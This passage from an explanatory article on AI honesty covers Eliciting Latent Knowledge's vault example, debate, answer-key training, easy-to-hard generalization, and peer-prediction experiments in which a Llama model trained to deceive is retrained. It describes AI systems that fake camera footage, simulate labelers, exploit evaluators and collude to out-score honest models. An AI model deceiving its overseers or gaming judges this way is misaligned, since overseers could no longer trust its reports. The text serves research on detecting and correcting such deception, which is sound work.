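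Christiano and colleagues think debate would not be enough even if it worked as well as its supporters hope. A neural network can learn to predict how proteins fold without anyone being able to explain its predictions, and building a system that can explain them might take far more resources. A debate can reveal only what the debaters can put into an argument that the judge understands. If the vault's AI relies on knowledge beyond that, the judge will still approve of the faked video.

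### Rewarding answers that can be checked

When an answer key exists, a developer can score answers against it instead of relying on an evaluator. With the 100 diamonds, scoring against the true locations would reverse the result, giving the honest reporter 100 and the human simulator 95. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training on the answer key produced the highest accuracy, 77.3%. That run rewarded the model for correctness, which the researchers then measured on problems the model hadn't trained on.

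The model did noticeably better on its training problems than on new ones, and the gap was larger than with an AI judge. The gap widened when the researchers used only a fifth of the data. They suggest that a trick for fooling a judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skills each apply to fewer problems. If so, a model may learn to exploit an evaluator from fewer examples than it needs to learn the subject.

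An answer key that covers only final answers also rewards a model that reaches the right number through bad reasoning. And keys can be wrong. In 1982 the SAT, an American college admission test, included a problem about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, not the more obvious 3 given by the ratio of the radii, because going around the larger circle adds a turn. As Qiu, Carroll and Allen recount in their slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, the person who set the problem got it wrong. A model trained on that key would score higher by predicting the examiner's answer than by working out the correct one.

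The main limitation is that the questions where people most need an honest report are usually the ones without a key.

### Training on easy cases and hoping honesty carries over

The first method Christiano and colleagues considered was to train a system on questions that people can answer reliably and then ask it harder ones. In their example, a weak AI operates the vault during training, and any tampering with the camera is clumsy enough for everyone to notice. The reporter learns from these scenes and then answers questions about a stronger AI's plans.

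*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes it as plausible that honesty on easy questions would carry over to harder ones, since the system already has to work out what is happening in order to predict the video. But a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would give, would also answer every easy question correctly, and would start giving wrong answers only when the plans became too clever for people to understand. The paper's argument is theoretical and includes no accuracy measurements.

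An experiment could test whether a system reports the truth or simulates its labelers by asking hard questions that the experimenter can answer but the labelers often get wrong. Suppose the labelers would get 60 of 100 such questions right, and the system knows enough to get 90 right. An honest system would score about 90%, while a perfect simulator would score 60% and repeat all 40 of the labelers' mistakes. The experimenter should check those 40 questions separately, because a system that scores 60% might be honest and simply not know the answers. If it gave the same wrong answers as the labelers, that would be a sign of simulation.

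Even a good result would cover only questions that somebody can answer. A system might be honest on those questions but not on harder ones, and nobody would have an answer key to detect the change.

### Peer prediction between models

Because peer prediction scores reports by comparing them with each other, it needs neither labels nor an answer key. Qiu and colleagues adapted it to language models in a paper for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without any help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model earns

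ln P(other answer, after reading) − ln P(other answer, before reading).

If its answer raises the probability from 10% to 30%, it earns 1.10. If its answer misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 5%, it loses 0.69.

The circle problem shows why this might favor knowledge. People who know the answer is 4 can also predict the common mistake of 3, while someone who believes the answer is 3 has no reason to expect a 4. The same is true of the capital of Pennsylvania. A good answer with its reasoning should therefore help the expert predict other answers, including mistaken ones.

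Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, although the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge worked less well. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Peer prediction did little for Llama models that hadn't been trained to deceive, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can undo deception, but not that it can teach a model anything new.

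They also compared individual scores with correctness. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no relation.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked better with small experts, while the AI judge worked better when it was large. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer does more harm. Peer prediction would therefore be useful for supervising models stronger than any available judge. But with the largest expert, the answers that scored higher were more often wrong.

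The researchers attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. That can't be the whole reason, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated right answers from an equal number of wrong ones would have a correlation of about 0.80 with correctness. Averaging scores and accuracy within each subject gives stronger results for some subjects. The correlation between the averages was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

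The method also depends on how many of the answering models are deceptive. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when only one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when there were two or three of them. A much smaller expert resisted deception better, though its results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as an unsolved problem.

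Models can also share a mistake without colluding, just as the same wrong physics answer can convince two reviewers. If developers trained all four models on labels from the same people and all became human simulators, peer prediction would reward them for agreeing about the fake diamond.
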